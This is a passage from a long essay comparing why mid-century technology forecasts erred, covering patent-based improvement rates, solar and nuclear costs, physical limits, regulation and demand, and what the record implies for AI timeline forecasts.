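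Most technologies have no long record of performance. In *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020), Singh, Triulzi and Magee divided the whole American patent system into 1,757 fields and used patent citations to estimate how fast each one improves. Patents cite earlier patents, and the method measures how many of these chains of citations run through the patents that a field builds on, compared with what chance would produce. Fields that score higher on this measure tend to improve faster. The estimates run from about 2 per cent a year, for mechanical hair removal, to more than 200 per cent, and most of the fastest fields are in software.

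These estimates are rough. The patent method estimates that solar panels improve by 16 per cent a year and electronic computation by 102 per cent, but the measured rates are 9.5 and 33 per cent. The method is better at separating fast fields from slow ones. It correctly places 26 of the thirty technologies with measured rates above or below 25 per cent a year, although the researchers used the same thirty to develop it, which makes it look more accurate than it is. The enormous spread in rates across the patent system is probably real, but an individual estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three.

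### What a small error does over 33 years

Kahn and Wiener were looking 33 years ahead, from 1967 to 2000. Over that period, a technology's performance grows about 66,000-fold if it improves by 40 per cent a year, a round figure near the rate for chips, and about 2.7-fold if it improves by 3 per cent a year. A forecaster who understands each field fairly well but guesses both rates a quarter too low would underestimate the final performance by a factor of about 12 in the first case and 1.3 in the second.

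| Actual rate | Guessed rate | Actual improvement by 2000 | Forecast improvement | Forecast too low by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 30% | 66,000 times | 5,800 times | 11.5 |
| 10% | 7.5% | 23 times | 11 times | 2.1 |
| 3% | 2.25% | 2.7 times | 2.1 times | 1.3 |

Someone who guessed 30 per cent instead of 40 would have understated the result in 2000 by a factor of more than eleven. The same proportional error in the slow field would make the forecast about a fifth too low, which few people would notice. When growth is slow, even a large error in the expected rate has a limited effect on the forecast. Dupree and West expected American energy use to grow nearly three times as fast as it did, yet after three decades their total was only about twice the actual one.

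This comparison depends on measuring errors as a proportion of the rate. An error of ten percentage points distorts a forecast just as much in a slow field as in a fast one. Guessing 13 per cent when the true rate is 3 per cent, for example, predicts a 56-fold improvement instead of a 2.7-fold one, an overestimate of about 21 times. Proportional errors seem the more natural assumption, because Farmer and Lafond found that yearly fluctuations in cost are larger where costs fall faster, almost in proportion to the rate. A few years of data therefore leave the trend much more uncertain, in percentage points, for memory chips than for milk.

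Compounding also magnifies overestimates. Guessing 50 per cent instead of 40 would have overstated the improvement almost tenfold. Compounding can therefore explain why numerical forecasts of computing missed by such large factors, but not why so many were too low.

### Solar panels and reactors in the same category

Of the ten energy series among Farmer and Lafond's original 66, four showed significant improvement in cost: solar panels, concentrating solar power, geothermal electricity and Danish wind turbines. The six that did not were nuclear electricity, crude oil, petrol, gas pipelines, gas-fired power stations and Brazilian ethanol. All four hardware series (transistors, memory chips, disk drives and laser diodes) improved quickly.

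Fossil fuels have hardly become cheaper. The price of coal in the United States has varied by a factor of about three over 150 years, and after inflation it was roughly the same in the early 2010s as in 1890. The cost of electricity from new American reactors rose over the same two decades in which computing costs collapsed. Farmer and Lafond describe the increase as two- or threefold, but the yearly rate they list, 0.13 in natural logarithms over twenty years of data, implies nearly twelvefold, so the size of the increase is unclear. They also cite work showing that experts' forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three for several decades.

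Construction costs per unit of capacity also rose in France and, more mildly, in several other countries, but they fell in South Korea, so nuclear plants do not always become more expensive to build. American costs still contradict both formulas, because they rose over time and as more reactors were built, and an experience curve fitted to them would have a positive b.

Solar panels, by contrast, cost $256 per watt in 1956, or about $1,910 in 2013 dollars, and by 2013 their real price had fallen by a factor of more than 2,300. Baumgärtner and Farmer find that since 1990 the panels and the rest of the installation have each become cheaper by about 12 per cent a year. Wind turbines, which forecasters often group with solar panels, became cheaper by only 4 per cent a year, and the cost of installing them did not fall.

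Official forecasters badly underrated solar power. In 2009, when the world had 23 gigawatts of solar capacity, the International Energy Agency, which advises the governments of mostly wealthy countries, projected about 244 gigawatts for 2030. The world passed that figure in 2016 and had roughly 2,000 gigawatts by the end of 2024. The projection implied growth of about 12 per cent a year, but actual growth was close to 35 per cent. For years, the agency's later reports showed annual installations levelling off while they kept rising. The agency calls these figures scenarios based on the policies that governments have adopted or announced, not predictions. Many readers used them as predictions anyway, and the scenarios were a poor guide to planning because they were too low year after year.

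Economists who model climate policy also forecast solar power poorly. Baumgärtner and Farmer compared their own forecasts with about 570 scenarios from 13 models, collected for a report by the United Nations' climate panel. About 85 per cent of the scenarios put the cost of building American solar plants in 2040 above the researchers' median forecast, and several assumed less global solar capacity in 2040 than already exists. Much of the gap arose because many scenarios started from outdated prices. Once the researchers corrected these, most of the scenarios agreed fairly well with the trend. Simple extrapolation would have given the right answer much earlier. A few people published such forecasts, but they attracted little attention.

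Battery progress surprised even researchers who measured technological improvement professionally. In 2008 Koh and Magee reported that no battery had overtaken the lead-acid type in energy stored per dollar, and they saw no consistent trend to suggest that one would. Lithium-ion battery packs have since fallen to about a tenth of their 2010 price. Koh and Magee fitted their long-term trend only to the best performer at each date, so a newer battery that was still more expensive but quickly getting cheaper could not affect it.

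Mid-century forecasters overrated nuclear power, whose costs rose, but later official forecasters underrated solar power, whose costs fell quickly, so the claim that forecasters overrate energy is too broad. How fast a technology's unit cost was falling seems to be a better predictor of whether forecasters overrated or underrated it than whether it belonged to energy or computing. This pattern also fits road freight and chips, but so few cases cannot establish a general rule.

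### Missing technologies and awkward measures

The databases contain mainly technologies that succeeded. Nagy and colleagues tested only technologies with at least ten consecutive years of cost and production figures. Supersonic airliners, personal helicopters and nuclear excavation never sold in large enough numbers to leave such a record. Farmer and Lafond then removed the technologies that were not clearly improving, including most of their energy series. Their error formula is therefore a fair guide to whether an established decline in cost will continue, but it does not estimate the odds that a new invention will start one. Kahn and Wiener needed those odds for many of their hundred items.

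The choice of measure can matter as much as the choice of technology. Triulzi and Magee put wind power's improvement at 9.2 per cent a year, more than twice the rate Baumgärtner and Farmer find for turbines. Batteries improved by 7 per cent a year in energy per kilogram between 1970 and 2004, but by less than 3 per cent a year when measured from 1884. In computing, Nordhaus's average of 55 per cent a year gives about thirty times as much improvement over 33 years as the 40 per cent in the worked example.

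Some measures also miss improvements that people paid for. Engine power per dollar has barely risen since the 1940s, but Koh and Magee suggest that manufacturers were spending money instead on making engines quieter, cleaner and more fuel-efficient. Safety requirements likewise raised the cost of a reactor without raising its output, so measuring dollars per kilowatt-hour shows only that a safer plant is more expensive.

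## Explanations and how they can be tested

Explaining a forecast's error means explaining both why the technology improved at the rate it did and why forecasters expected a different rate. Road freight hardly became cheaper in half a century, but nobody overrated it, because nobody in 1967 predicted that lorries would come to cost a thousandth as much to run. Some of the usual explanations concern machines and their markets, and others concern the people who made the forecasts.

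### The energy it takes to move things

The physicist James Kakalios told Big Think that the science fiction writers of the 1950s expected a revolution in energy, but the world got one in information. He argued that atoms and their chemical bonds limit what people can do with energy without nuclear power, while little except human cleverness limits how people store and send information. On this view, a technology improves quickly when it is far from its physical limit and more slowly as it gets close.

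Two formulas cover much of transport:

kinetic energy = ½mv²

power needed to push through the air = ½ρAv³

Here m is the vehicle's mass, v its speed, ρ the density of the air and A the vehicle's frontal area, adjusted for streamlining. A car that doubles its speed meets twice as much air each second and gives each kilogram of it four times as much energy, so it needs eight times the power. The same trip takes half as long, so the car uses four times the energy.

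The Cambridge physicist David MacKay calculated the power needed for motorway driving in *Cars II*, a chapter available online from Life Itself. At 70 miles an hour (31 metres a second), with an air density of 1.3 kilograms per cubic metre and an effective frontal area of about 1 square metre, a car needs about 20 kilowatts to overcome air resistance. A petrol engine wastes three-quarters of the energy in its fuel, so the car burns fuel at about 80 kilowatts. Even a perfect engine would cut that only to a quarter. MacKay concluded that no car of the same shape could use as little as a hundredth of the energy at that speed.

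The cube law compares different speeds for the same vehicle in the same air, so it does not rule out fast travel. By MacKay's figures, an airliner at 560 miles an hour uses about a third as much energy per seat for each mile as a car with only the driver in it does at 70. The aircraft flies in thin air and shares its drag among hundreds of people. But it also has to push air downwards to stay up, so the engines must provide two forces, as Life Itself sets out in another of MacKay's chapters:

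thrust = ½cρAv² + ½(mg)²/(ρv²S)

In the first term, c is the drag coefficient and A is now the plain frontal area. In the second, mg is the aircraft's weight and S is the cross-section of the air that the wings push down, roughly the square of the wingspan. The first force grows with speed and the second shrinks, so at a given height each aircraft has a speed that uses the least energy per mile. With MacKay's values for a Boeing 747, that speed is about 500 miles an hour, somewhat slower than airlines fly it. At twice that speed and the same height, the aircraft would need slightly more than twice the energy per mile.

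A supersonic airliner can raise its best speed by flying higher, but it then has to overcome the drag of its shock waves. Concorde's wings produced about seven times as much lift as drag, while UBC's *Air Transport* gives a ratio of 17 for the 747. Ordinary jets have little room to improve either. According to UBC's *A Simple Approach to the Energy Cost of Flying*, lift-to-drag ratios have not improved enormously since the Boeing 707's prototype flew in 1954, and engine efficiency has doubled in fifty years, from 17 to 35 per cent. A perfect engine would be less than three times as efficient as one at 35 per cent.

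### How far computers were from their limit

In a December 1959 lecture, published as *There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom* (Feynman, 1960), the physicist Richard Feynman allowed about a hundred atoms to store each bit, a single yes-or-no unit of information. He estimated that 24 million books, covering everything of interest in the world's libraries, would fit in a cube one two-hundredth of an inch wide, the size of a barely visible speck of dust. He saw nothing in the laws of physics to stop engineers from making computer parts enormously smaller.

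Energy does set a minimum. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that discarding information must release heat. Landauer, in *Irreversibility and Heat Generation in the Computing Process*, put the least possible amount at about kT for each such step, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. Quantum Zeitgeist's *The Landauer Limit* (2026) gives the exact form for erasing one bit:

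minimum heat = kT ln 2

At room temperature, this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The following rough calculation compares it with real machines:

1. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the energy efficiency of CMOS microprocessors*, put the efficiency of Nvidia's H100, a chip for AI, at about 1.4 × 10¹² operations per joule.
2. They also estimate that modern processors do about 10¹⁵ times as many calculations per joule as ENIAC did in 1946. ENIAC therefore used about 700 joules for each one.
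3. Suppose that one calculation erases 10,000 bits, which is only a round number. The minimum is then about 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules.
4. ENIAC used more than 10¹⁹ times the minimum, and the H100 still uses about 25,000 times the minimum.

A car engine's energy efficiency can improve by a factor of four, whereas that of the first electronic computers could improve by a factor of more than ten billion billion. Present chip designs will stop well short of the minimum possible energy use. Ho and his co-authors give even odds that efficiency will stop improving before it reaches 200 times that of the H100. The minimum applies only to discarding information, although Landauer (1994), in *Zig Zag Path to Understanding*, recalled that physicists in the 1950s casually assumed it applied to every logical step.

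Physics therefore explains well why aircraft stopped getting faster while chips kept improving, but it explains prices less well. Splitting uranium releases over a million times as much energy as burning the same weight of coal, yet nuclear power fell short of its forecasts. An 80-kilogram person in low orbit has about 680 kilowatt-hours of kinetic energy, equivalent to little more than $100 worth of electricity, but a seat on a rocket costs tens of millions of dollars. Solar cells are the hardest case for physics to explain. The first practical ones, in 1954, turned 6 per cent of sunlight into electricity, and an ordinary cell can never exceed about a third. Efficiency has risen about fourfold, which explains very little of a price fall of more than two thousandfold. Most of that fall came from cheaper manufacturing.

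### Small units and tangled designs

A different explanation is that small products get cheaper because manufacturers make so many of them. In *Granular Technologies to Accelerate Decarbonization*, Wilson, Grubler and colleagues (2020) call technologies with small, cheap units, like solar panels, "granular" and those with large, expensive units, like power stations, "lumpy". They predict that granular technologies will spread faster and get cheaper faster, because each new unit is another chance to learn. In their data on energy technologies, unit size accounts for only about a third of the variation in learning rates, and unit cost for only about a fifth of the variation in how fast technologies spread. They also found that, in a set of 350 electricity projects, larger nuclear and hydroelectric plants tended to have worse cost overruns, while larger solar and wind projects tended to have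 smaller ones.

The number of units built can affect how far a technology's cost falls, even if every technology gets cheaper by the same percentage with each doubling. The world's 2,000 gigawatts of solar capacity at the end of 2024 equal about 5 billion 400-watt panels, or 32 doublings from the first panel. Companies and governments have built about 650 power reactors, a little over nine doublings. If each doubling cut the cost by 20 per cent, panels would have become more than a thousand times cheaper, but reactors only about eight times.

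Speed matters as well as size. Flyvbjerg (2021), in *Four Ways to Scale Up*, argues that ventures grow successfully when they repeat a standard module quickly, and that slow, custom-built projects, though very common, usually fail to grow. Climateer's *Which Technologies Have Learning Curves?* makes the same point by contrasting a technology that needs ten years to test a new idea with solar, where a company can build an entire factory in much less time. It also reports that the cost of anything people dig out of the ground generally does not follow a learning curve, which fits the flat price of coal.

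McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, offer a mathematical reason why complicated designs improve slowly. In their model, a product is a set of parts, each with a cost, and engineers improve it by trial and error:

1. Pick a part at random.
2. Find all the other parts that a change to it would affect.
3. Draw new costs at random for the whole group.
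4. Keep the change if the group's total cost falls. Otherwise reject it.

If every change affects d parts, counting the one picked, the cost eventually follows

cost ∝ t^(−1/(γd))

where t is the number of attempts and γ measures how hard it is to find a cheaper version of a single part. Take γ as 1. If parts do not affect each other, d is 1 and doubling the number of attempts halves the cost. If each change affects three parts, doubling the attempts cuts the cost by only about 20 per cent, a typical figure for real products. To halve the cost, engineers need 2^d times as many attempts, which is 8 when d is 3 and 1,024 when d is 10. A random change to ten parts at once will almost always make at least some of them worse.

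The total number of parts does not affect this long-run rate. A chip with billions of transistors can therefore improve faster than a reactor with far fewer parts. This happens if engineers can change one part of the chip's manufacturing process without redesigning the rest, but must recalculate the safety of everything around a reactor pipe when they move it. When only one group of parts is hard to improve, that group eventually makes up most of the cost, and progress comes in rare jumps.

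The model has two gaps. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) argues that models of this kind leave out the exchange between science and technology, which is how the transistor replaced the vacuum tube. The model can also explain why reactors improved slowly, but not why American nuclear costs rose, because it accepts only changes that save money.

Road vehicles are the strongest evidence against unit size as a full explanation. Manufacturers have made billions of cars and lorries, yet the cost of road freight fell by only 0.6 per cent a year. Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that cars spread slowly for such a small product, because they needed roads and changed how people lived. They also point out that small units cannot always replace large ones, such as on long-haul flights. The Boeing 747 sold very well despite being huge and complicated.

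Factory-built small reactors would test the theory directly, because they use the same fission process in smaller, repeated units. The leading American project, which planned six small reactors for a group of utilities in Utah and neighbouring states, ended in 2023 after its estimated cost rose. Construction had not started, and testing the theory requires a long run of identical units, so the project's end does not refute it.

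### Hall's case against regulation

The most ambitious explanation comes from *Where Is My Flying Car?* by the computer scientist and engineer J. Storrs Hall. Hall agrees that mid-century forecasters were wrong mainly about technologies that needed a lot of energy, but he thinks the future they described was possible. He says the energy available to each American grew 2 per cent a year from George Washington's presidency to Jimmy Carter's. Hall calls this the Henry Adams curve, after the historian who wrote about it. The curve went flat in the 1970s, and money and talent then moved into fields such as computing, which did not need more energy.

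Hall blames a culture that came to fear energy itself, and the rules and lawsuits that followed. Adam Thierer, who reviewed the book for the magazine *Discourse*, agrees. In a post announcing the review, *The Most Important Technology Policy Book of the Past Quarter Century* (Technology Liberation Front, 2022), he quotes Hall's remark that the "Great Stagnation" in productivity was really a "Great Strangulation".

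The book's best evidence is about particular machines. By 1933 Pitcairn had an aircraft that could land vertically, fold its rotor blades and drive on a road. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* summarises Hall's account of a later machine, Molt Taylor's Aerocar, which was certified seven years after its first flight. Taylor was still negotiating with Ford to mass-produce it in 1975. By his own account, federal agencies blocked the plan because so many people would want an Aerocar that air traffic control could not cope. For nuclear power, Hall says costs fell by about 25 per cent with each doubling of capacity in the 1950s and 1960s, then rose sharply after Carter created the Department of Energy in 1977.

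Hall is right that energy use per person stopped growing. Americans used about 11 kilowatts each in 1970 and a little under 12 in 2000. If use per person had grown by 2 per cent a year, it would have reached about 20 kilowatts in 2000, and the country's total would have been about 175 exajoules, almost exactly Dupree's revised forecast.

The long history of the curve is doubtful, though. At 2 per cent growth a year, energy use would have multiplied about 41 times from 1789 to 1977. That implies Americans in Washington's day used less than 300 watts each, about three times the energy in their food, but they burned many times that in firewood. A reader commenting on Overcoming Bias' *Elois Ate Your Flying Car* makes a related objection, that energy use per person rose in waves, levelling off before coal and again between the world wars. The plateau of the 1970s may therefore have been less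 unusual than Hall thinks.

Hall's dates for nuclear power are also wrong. Reactors finished by the start of 1977 had cost about three times their original estimates, and utilities had begun cancelling orders two years earlier. Some of the earlier fall in costs may reflect fixed prices that hid manufacturers' losses. Hall's example from 1971 fits the timing better. That year a federal court required the Atomic Energy Commission to assess the environmental effects of new plants, and according to Hall the commission suspended licensing for 18 months while it wrote new rules. Regulation made American reactors more expensive, as Montgomery and Quirk's account also suggests, but the government helped the industry too. Craig and colleagues cite the Price-Anderson Act, which limited what the industry would have to pay after an accident.

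Other countries' experience gives Hall only partial support. Reactor costs rose even in France, where the state strongly backed nuclear power. They fell in South Korea, but that could be due to either better rules or building the same design repeatedly. No country has flying cars in everyday use. The Soviet Union had no American-style lawsuits and little environmental lobbying, and it did not produce them either, though it restricted its citizens in other ways.

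The effect of lawsuits is easier to test, because the law changed. American manufacturers sold nearly 18,000 light aircraft in 1978 but fewer than 1,000 in 1994, and many blamed the cost of liability. Congress then barred most lawsuits over aircraft more than 18 years old. Sales roughly tripled by 2000, which suggests the old law had probably done some damage, but were still only about a sixth of the 1978 figure. Even at their peak, aircraft sales were tiny compared with car sales, which were in the millions. Hall also estimates that lawsuits and legal work have cost the United States half its potential economy, a figure he reaches by treating a yearly cost of 2 per cent of output as lost growth. The Roots of Progress' *Progress, stagnation, and flying cars*, a largely admiring review, reports the economist Noah Smith's reply that saving 2 per cent once is different from growing 2 per cent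 faster every year.

Flying cars also have problems that regulation did not cause. Seliger (2020), in a review that shares the title of Hall's book, *Where Is My Flying Car?*, replies that flying is difficult, takes a lot of energy and has terrible consequences when it goes wrong. American private aircraft have about one fatal accident for every 100,000 hours of flight. At 150 miles an hour, that is several times the rate per mile for cars, even though pilots have far more training than drivers. Hall accepts that flying cars would require a new air traffic system. On his figures, replacing one American car in a hundred would mean about 15 times as many aircraft. Everybody underneath would also hear their noise.

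Noise also led the United States to ban supersonic flight over its land in 1973. The ban closed many routes to Concorde, but the aircraft never recovered its development cost even on Atlantic routes, where the ban did not apply. In June 2025 President Trump ordered the Federal Aviation Administration to lift the ban. Supersonic airliners should return after it ends if Hall is right, but there will be few of them if fuel and demand are the real obstacles.

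The biggest problem for Hall's theory is that computing pulled ahead too early. Koh and Magee found that information technologies had improved several times as fast as energy technologies since the nineteenth century, long before the rules and the counterculture that Hall blames. The movement of talent from energy to computing in the 1970s therefore cannot have started the gap.

### What people were willing to pay for

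Higher prices made Americans use less energy in the 1970s, and they could do so partly because they had been wasting so much. In 1973 the American Physical Society sponsored a study at Princeton that compared energy use with the minimum that thermodynamics requires and found great potential for savings. People want warm rooms and cold food, so an economy can grow without using more energy if its heaters and refrigerators improve. If the demand explanation is right, any technology should have fallen short of its forecasts when forecasters assumed that customers would keep buying more of the same thing.

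Speed is harder to judge. The Roots of Progress reports Hall's finding, from studies of travel, that people in all societies travel about an hour a day on average, whether on foot or by car. If that is right, people mostly use faster transport to go further. Doubling the distance they can cover in an hour quadruples the area they can reach, so a steady time budget is an argument for fast personal vehicles. That reasoning applies poorly to fast airliners, because few people could use them daily and only part of each journey is spent in the air.

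The same review notes that a trip between San Francisco and Los Angeles takes half a day, including time at the airports, though the flight is only 90 minutes. If the whole trip takes five hours, an aircraft twice as fast saves 45 minutes, or 15 per cent. On a transatlantic trip with seven hours in the air and four on the ground, it saves almost a third of the total time. If the faster ticket costs an extra $2,000, it is worth buying only for passengers who value their time at more than $550 an hour, and there are too few of them to fill a thousand aircraft.

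Computing had the opposite experience, because cheaper machines found customers who had never wanted one before. Economists describe how buyers respond to price with a formula:

Q = aP^(−ε)

Price elasticity measures how strongly buyers respond to a change in price. With a constant elasticity of 0.5, halving the price raises sales by 41 per cent, and total spending falls by 29 per cent. With an elasticity of 1.5, the same price cut multiplies sales by 2.8 and raises spending by 41 per cent. In the second case, manufacturers have more money for research and get more practice in production, so the price can fall again. Payroll, spreadsheets, games and pocket telephones each brought computing new buyers, who needed a lower price than earlier users had.

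The demand explanation is weakest for nuclear power in France. The oil embargo made fossil fuel more expensive everywhere, which should have helped reactors. American utilities cancelled orders, but the French government ordered reactors in large batches, and by 2000 they supplied about three-quarters of the country's electricity. The effect of the same shock therefore depended on who made the decisions and who bore the risk. Demand also fails to explain the growth of solar power, which was fastest when electricity demand in rich countries was hardly growing, at first because governments subsidised it and later because it was cheap.

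### How forecasters reasoned

One theory of why forecasters didn't see this coming is that they extended whatever had recently changed most visibly. A sixty-year-old in 1967 had been born when aircraft could barely fly and had since seen people in orbit. Computers had improved even faster, but few people had seen one and fewer knew what a calculation cost. The theory predicts that people overrate visible progress and overlook progress they would have to measure. It fits the speed curves and the hopes for reactors, but not the official solar scenarios, which levelled off even though the agency had excellent data on rapid growth.

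Extrapolation worked well for chips, so it is not inherently a mistake. Albright attributes the good forecasts of computing to sustained trends, and adds that falling costs kept those trends going by making it cheaper to invent new products and allowing more people to contribute. This would make computing easier to forecast than other fields, regardless of the forecasters' skill. But even a long trend can break, as the one for passenger aircraft did. Asking what was driving each trend would have given forecasters better reasons to trust the one for chips, because chips were far from any physical limit and every price cut brought in new buyers.

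Albright's explanation also does not account for people in the industry who ignored the trend, as RCA did in 1968. Ceruzzi's explanation, that people picture a new machine in its first use, fits RCA better, because RCA seems to have imagined 2000 as a world with more mainframes. It fits nuclear energy less well, because forecasters who had first seen it in a bomb went on to imagine it powering aircraft, generating electricity and digging canals.

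Institutional interest affected energy forecasts. Craig and colleagues describe a graph that President Nixon's staff produced within a month of the embargo, in which American oil imports fell to zero by 1980. The graph had little or no analysis behind it, and imports in 1980 were higher than in 1973. An interest in selling raises forecasts where an organisation already believes in its product. But it cannot explain why RCA forecast so few computers or why Watson Sr expected so little of them at IBM.

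One wrong assumption may also explain many of the errors. Wang suggests that many of the failed predictions in *Popular Mechanics* depended on very cheap nuclear energy. If so, the dozens of misses in energy and transport are weaker evidence of bad judgement than they appear. The assumption explains the failed predictions of undersea cities better than those of family aircraft. A small aeroplane already gets about 14 miles to the gallon, much like a large pickup truck, so free fuel would not have made flying cheap or easy.

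The opposite mistake became common after computers succeeded. In *Moore's Curse*, published in IEEE Spectrum, the energy scholar Vaclav Smil complains that the rapid progress of electronics has led people to expect the same elsewhere. A reviewer of one of his books in American Affairs agrees that no other field can shrink its product as far as computing can. But Smil counts solar cells among the products that gained from advances in electronics, so it would have been wrong to rule out rapid progress in all energy technologies.

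### Four test cases

Early AI is a useful test because forecasters overrated it, even though it was a kind of computing. In the 1959 lecture, Feynman said that computers with millions of times as many elements could make judgements and, in effect, recognise a face, but that such a machine might be the size of the Pentagon if built with the components of the day. At Nordhaus's average rate of 55 per cent a year, performance takes about 32 years to improve a millionfold, which points to about 1991. That is later than most of the dates AI's founders predicted, but still more than twenty years before computers could match people at recognising faces. The founders had too little computing power and did not know how to use more of it. Their first programs proved theorems and played draughts, and it was natural to expect that tasks that looked easier, such as seeing, would soon follow.

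The table compares the explanations on four cases. Forecasters underrated solar power and overrated the other three.

| Explanation | Solar power | Nuclear power | Supersonic flight | Early AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical limits | Poor: efficiency rose only about fourfold | Poor: uranium holds ample energy | Good: shock waves add drag and fuel costs | Partial: small computers held it back, but no law of physics did |
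| Unit size and complexity | Good: billions of identical panels | Good on slow improvement, poor on rising costs | Good on Concorde, but large slower jets succeeded | Poor: programs were cheap to copy and change, yet progress was slow |
| Regulation and culture | Poor: an energy technology thrived after the 1970s | Partial: rules raised American costs | Partial: the ban did not apply over oceans | Poor: there were hardly any rules |
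| Demand and prices | Partial: subsidies came first, then low prices | Good in the United States, poor in France | Good: few people would pay for the time saved | Poor: people wanted it, but it did not work |
| Extending visible progress | Poor: official scenarios ignored the trend | Good: forecasters extended demand and orders | Good: forecasters extended aircraft speeds | Good: forecasters extended the first successes |

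No single explanation fits all four cases well. Physical limits and unit size are the strongest pair, since each explains cases the other doesn't. Chips were tiny, sold in vast numbers and began very far from their physical limits. Lorries also sold in vast numbers but had little room to improve. Reactors had plenty of energy to draw on but came in large, complicated units, and supersonic airliners had neither advantage. Solar panels show that manufacturing can have room to improve even when efficiency is close to its limit.

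Demand explains the difference only in combination with these two. Cheaper chips attracted new buyers, whose money paid for the next improvement, but strong demand for a thinking machine in 1960 could not produce one. Regulation partly explains why American reactors cost more than they had to and why Concorde had so few routes, but it fails as a general explanation because the gap between computing and energy is much older than the rules. Culture probably affected which energy technologies received help more than how much progress there was, since many environmentalists who opposed reactors also campaigned for solar subsidies.

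The explanations based on forecasters' reasoning also hold up under testing, but they can explain only why people expected supersonic travel, not why it failed to spread. Explaining an error requires a reason for both the forecast and the outcome. Nuclear forecasters assumed that demand and orders would keep growing, when large plants were becoming more expensive and demand was about to slow. Computer forecasters took the expensive central machine for granted while the chip was making it unnecessary.

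## What the record implies for AI timelines

Some readers of the mid-century record conclude that bold technology forecasts usually fail, so people who expect powerful AI soon should push back their estimates. Others reply that AI belongs with computing, where forecasters who followed trends did well and many underestimated how much would change. Holden Karnofsky, who commissioned the study of the three science fiction writers, thinks a middling record is good enough to take forecasts of enormous change seriously. All of them rely on much the same evidence and differ mainly in which old forecasts they compare AI with.

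### Should a poor record push the dates back?

Luu graded professional futurists harshly but does not argue that AI will come late. Transformative AI means AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Luu finds a 10, 50 or 80 per cent chance of its arrival by 2100 plausible, as long as the forecaster admits to guessing. Luu objects to forecasts that look rigorous but depend on a number nobody knows.

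The people who predicted well in Luu's review knew their subjects in detail. In 2004 the software engineer Steve Yegge made nine predictions, mostly about the next five to ten years, and got about half of them right. In internal memos of the 1990s, people at Microsoft foresaw that the web browser would become a platform for other software, as Windows was. Detailed knowledge didn't guarantee accuracy, since Microsoft's Steve Ballmer later gave the iPhone "no chance" of a significant market share. But if such knowledge improves forecasts, specialists' forecasts of AI deserve more weight than generalists'. In the 2022 tournament, the specialists expected faster progress and came closer to the truth.

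Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists from Princeton, argue more directly for delay in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They distinguish inventing AI methods, building products from them and getting people to adopt the products. Each has its own pace, and they expect the transformative effects to take decades. Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, explains that they expect slow effects even if AI's abilities keep advancing rapidly. They are therefore predicting a delay in AI's effects on the economy, whereas most AI timelines are about what AI will be able to do.

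Old forecasts support that distinction. *Futurism's Track Record*, which draws on wide but unsystematic reading, concludes that futurists judged feasibility fairly well but were poor at predicting social effects or which products would sell. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, later a co-author of *AI 2027*, published a description of the world in 2026 that fits the same pattern. Narayanan and Kapoor call its technical predictions "eerily accurate" but say its social predictions mostly pointed the wrong way, and Kokotajlo has conceded the second point.

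The usual reply, that AI is spreading faster than earlier technologies did, relies on counts of users, which do not measure how much people use it. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) states that 40 per cent of American employees said they used AI at work, up from 20 per cent in 2023, and that AI took two years to reach a level of adoption that the internet took about five years to reach. But AI runs on phones and computers that people already own, and Narayanan and Kapoor cite an estimate that generative AI assisted only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of American working hours in 2024. *When will average people feel AI's impact?* (Lambert, September 2026) still called AI "a rounding error in everyday life".

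*AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that gradual early effects do not prove that later effects will be gradual. The delay between release and wide use also varies by industry. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that programmers widely adopted coding assistants within one to four years of release, while medical systems that match human accuracy in research often need another three to five years for approval, integration and training. A forecast that assumes the same delay across the economy would overestimate it for programming and underestimate it for many other industries.

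*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk in November 2025, sets out what the two camps agree on. It defines "strong AGI" as AI that does virtually everything people can do, as well as the best of them but faster and cheaper. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their "normal technology" framework will have failed if companies develop and deploy strong AGI within a decade. Three of the *AI 2027* writers give median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for its arrival. The history of electricity is not enough to determine which side is right about the timing.

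Both camps also expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. If mathematics counts as science, even the enthusiasts were too cautious, given OpenAI's results of October 2026.

### Is a middling record good enough?

Karnofsky notes that the science fiction writers put little effort into their forecasts, giving no probabilities and little reasoning, yet Asimov and Clarke got roughly half of their long-range technology predictions right. He expects researchers on AI timelines to do better because they have spent thousands of hours on their reports and have practised estimating probabilities. Even if they do no better than Heinlein, he thinks their forecasts are worth taking seriously, because AI could make this the most important century in history.

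Luu replies that Karnofsky repeatedly rounds up. Karnofsky leaves near misses out of the hit rates instead of counting them as misses. Some of the successes were hardly predictions because no outcome could have proved them wrong, including a string of questions about what computers might do to professional sport. Karnofsky also read a review of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 as finding 12 per cent of them true. That figure was the share of "true" grades among all the grades volunteers gave, and the volunteers did not all grade the same predictions. Averaging the grades for each prediction first leaves only 3 of the 105 clearly true. Luu is right about the method, but counting a prediction as true when "true" was its most common grade gives 14, or 13 per cent, which is close to Karnofsky's figure.

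They disagree more deeply about whether the newer forecasts are better. Luu argues that adding probabilities to a weak model doesn't make it accurate, and uses Ajeya Cotra's model as an example. Cotra is not a chip specialist, and her model's chance of transformative AI by 2100 ranges from 34 per cent if computers stop improving to 88 per cent if computing power becomes unlimited and free. But these are the most extreme assumptions possible, so a more ordinary mistake about chips would change the estimate much less.

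Karnofsky's conclusion holds despite most of Luu's corrections, because even a 10 per cent chance of an economic transformation within twenty years would be worth preparing for. But with a threshold that low, the novelists' hit rates hardly matter, and they cannot help anyone decide whether to expect the transformation in 2030 or 2060. Asimov was right about half the time on difficult predictions, the kind most like AI timelines, and Heinlein was almost never right.

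### How the comparison changes the answer

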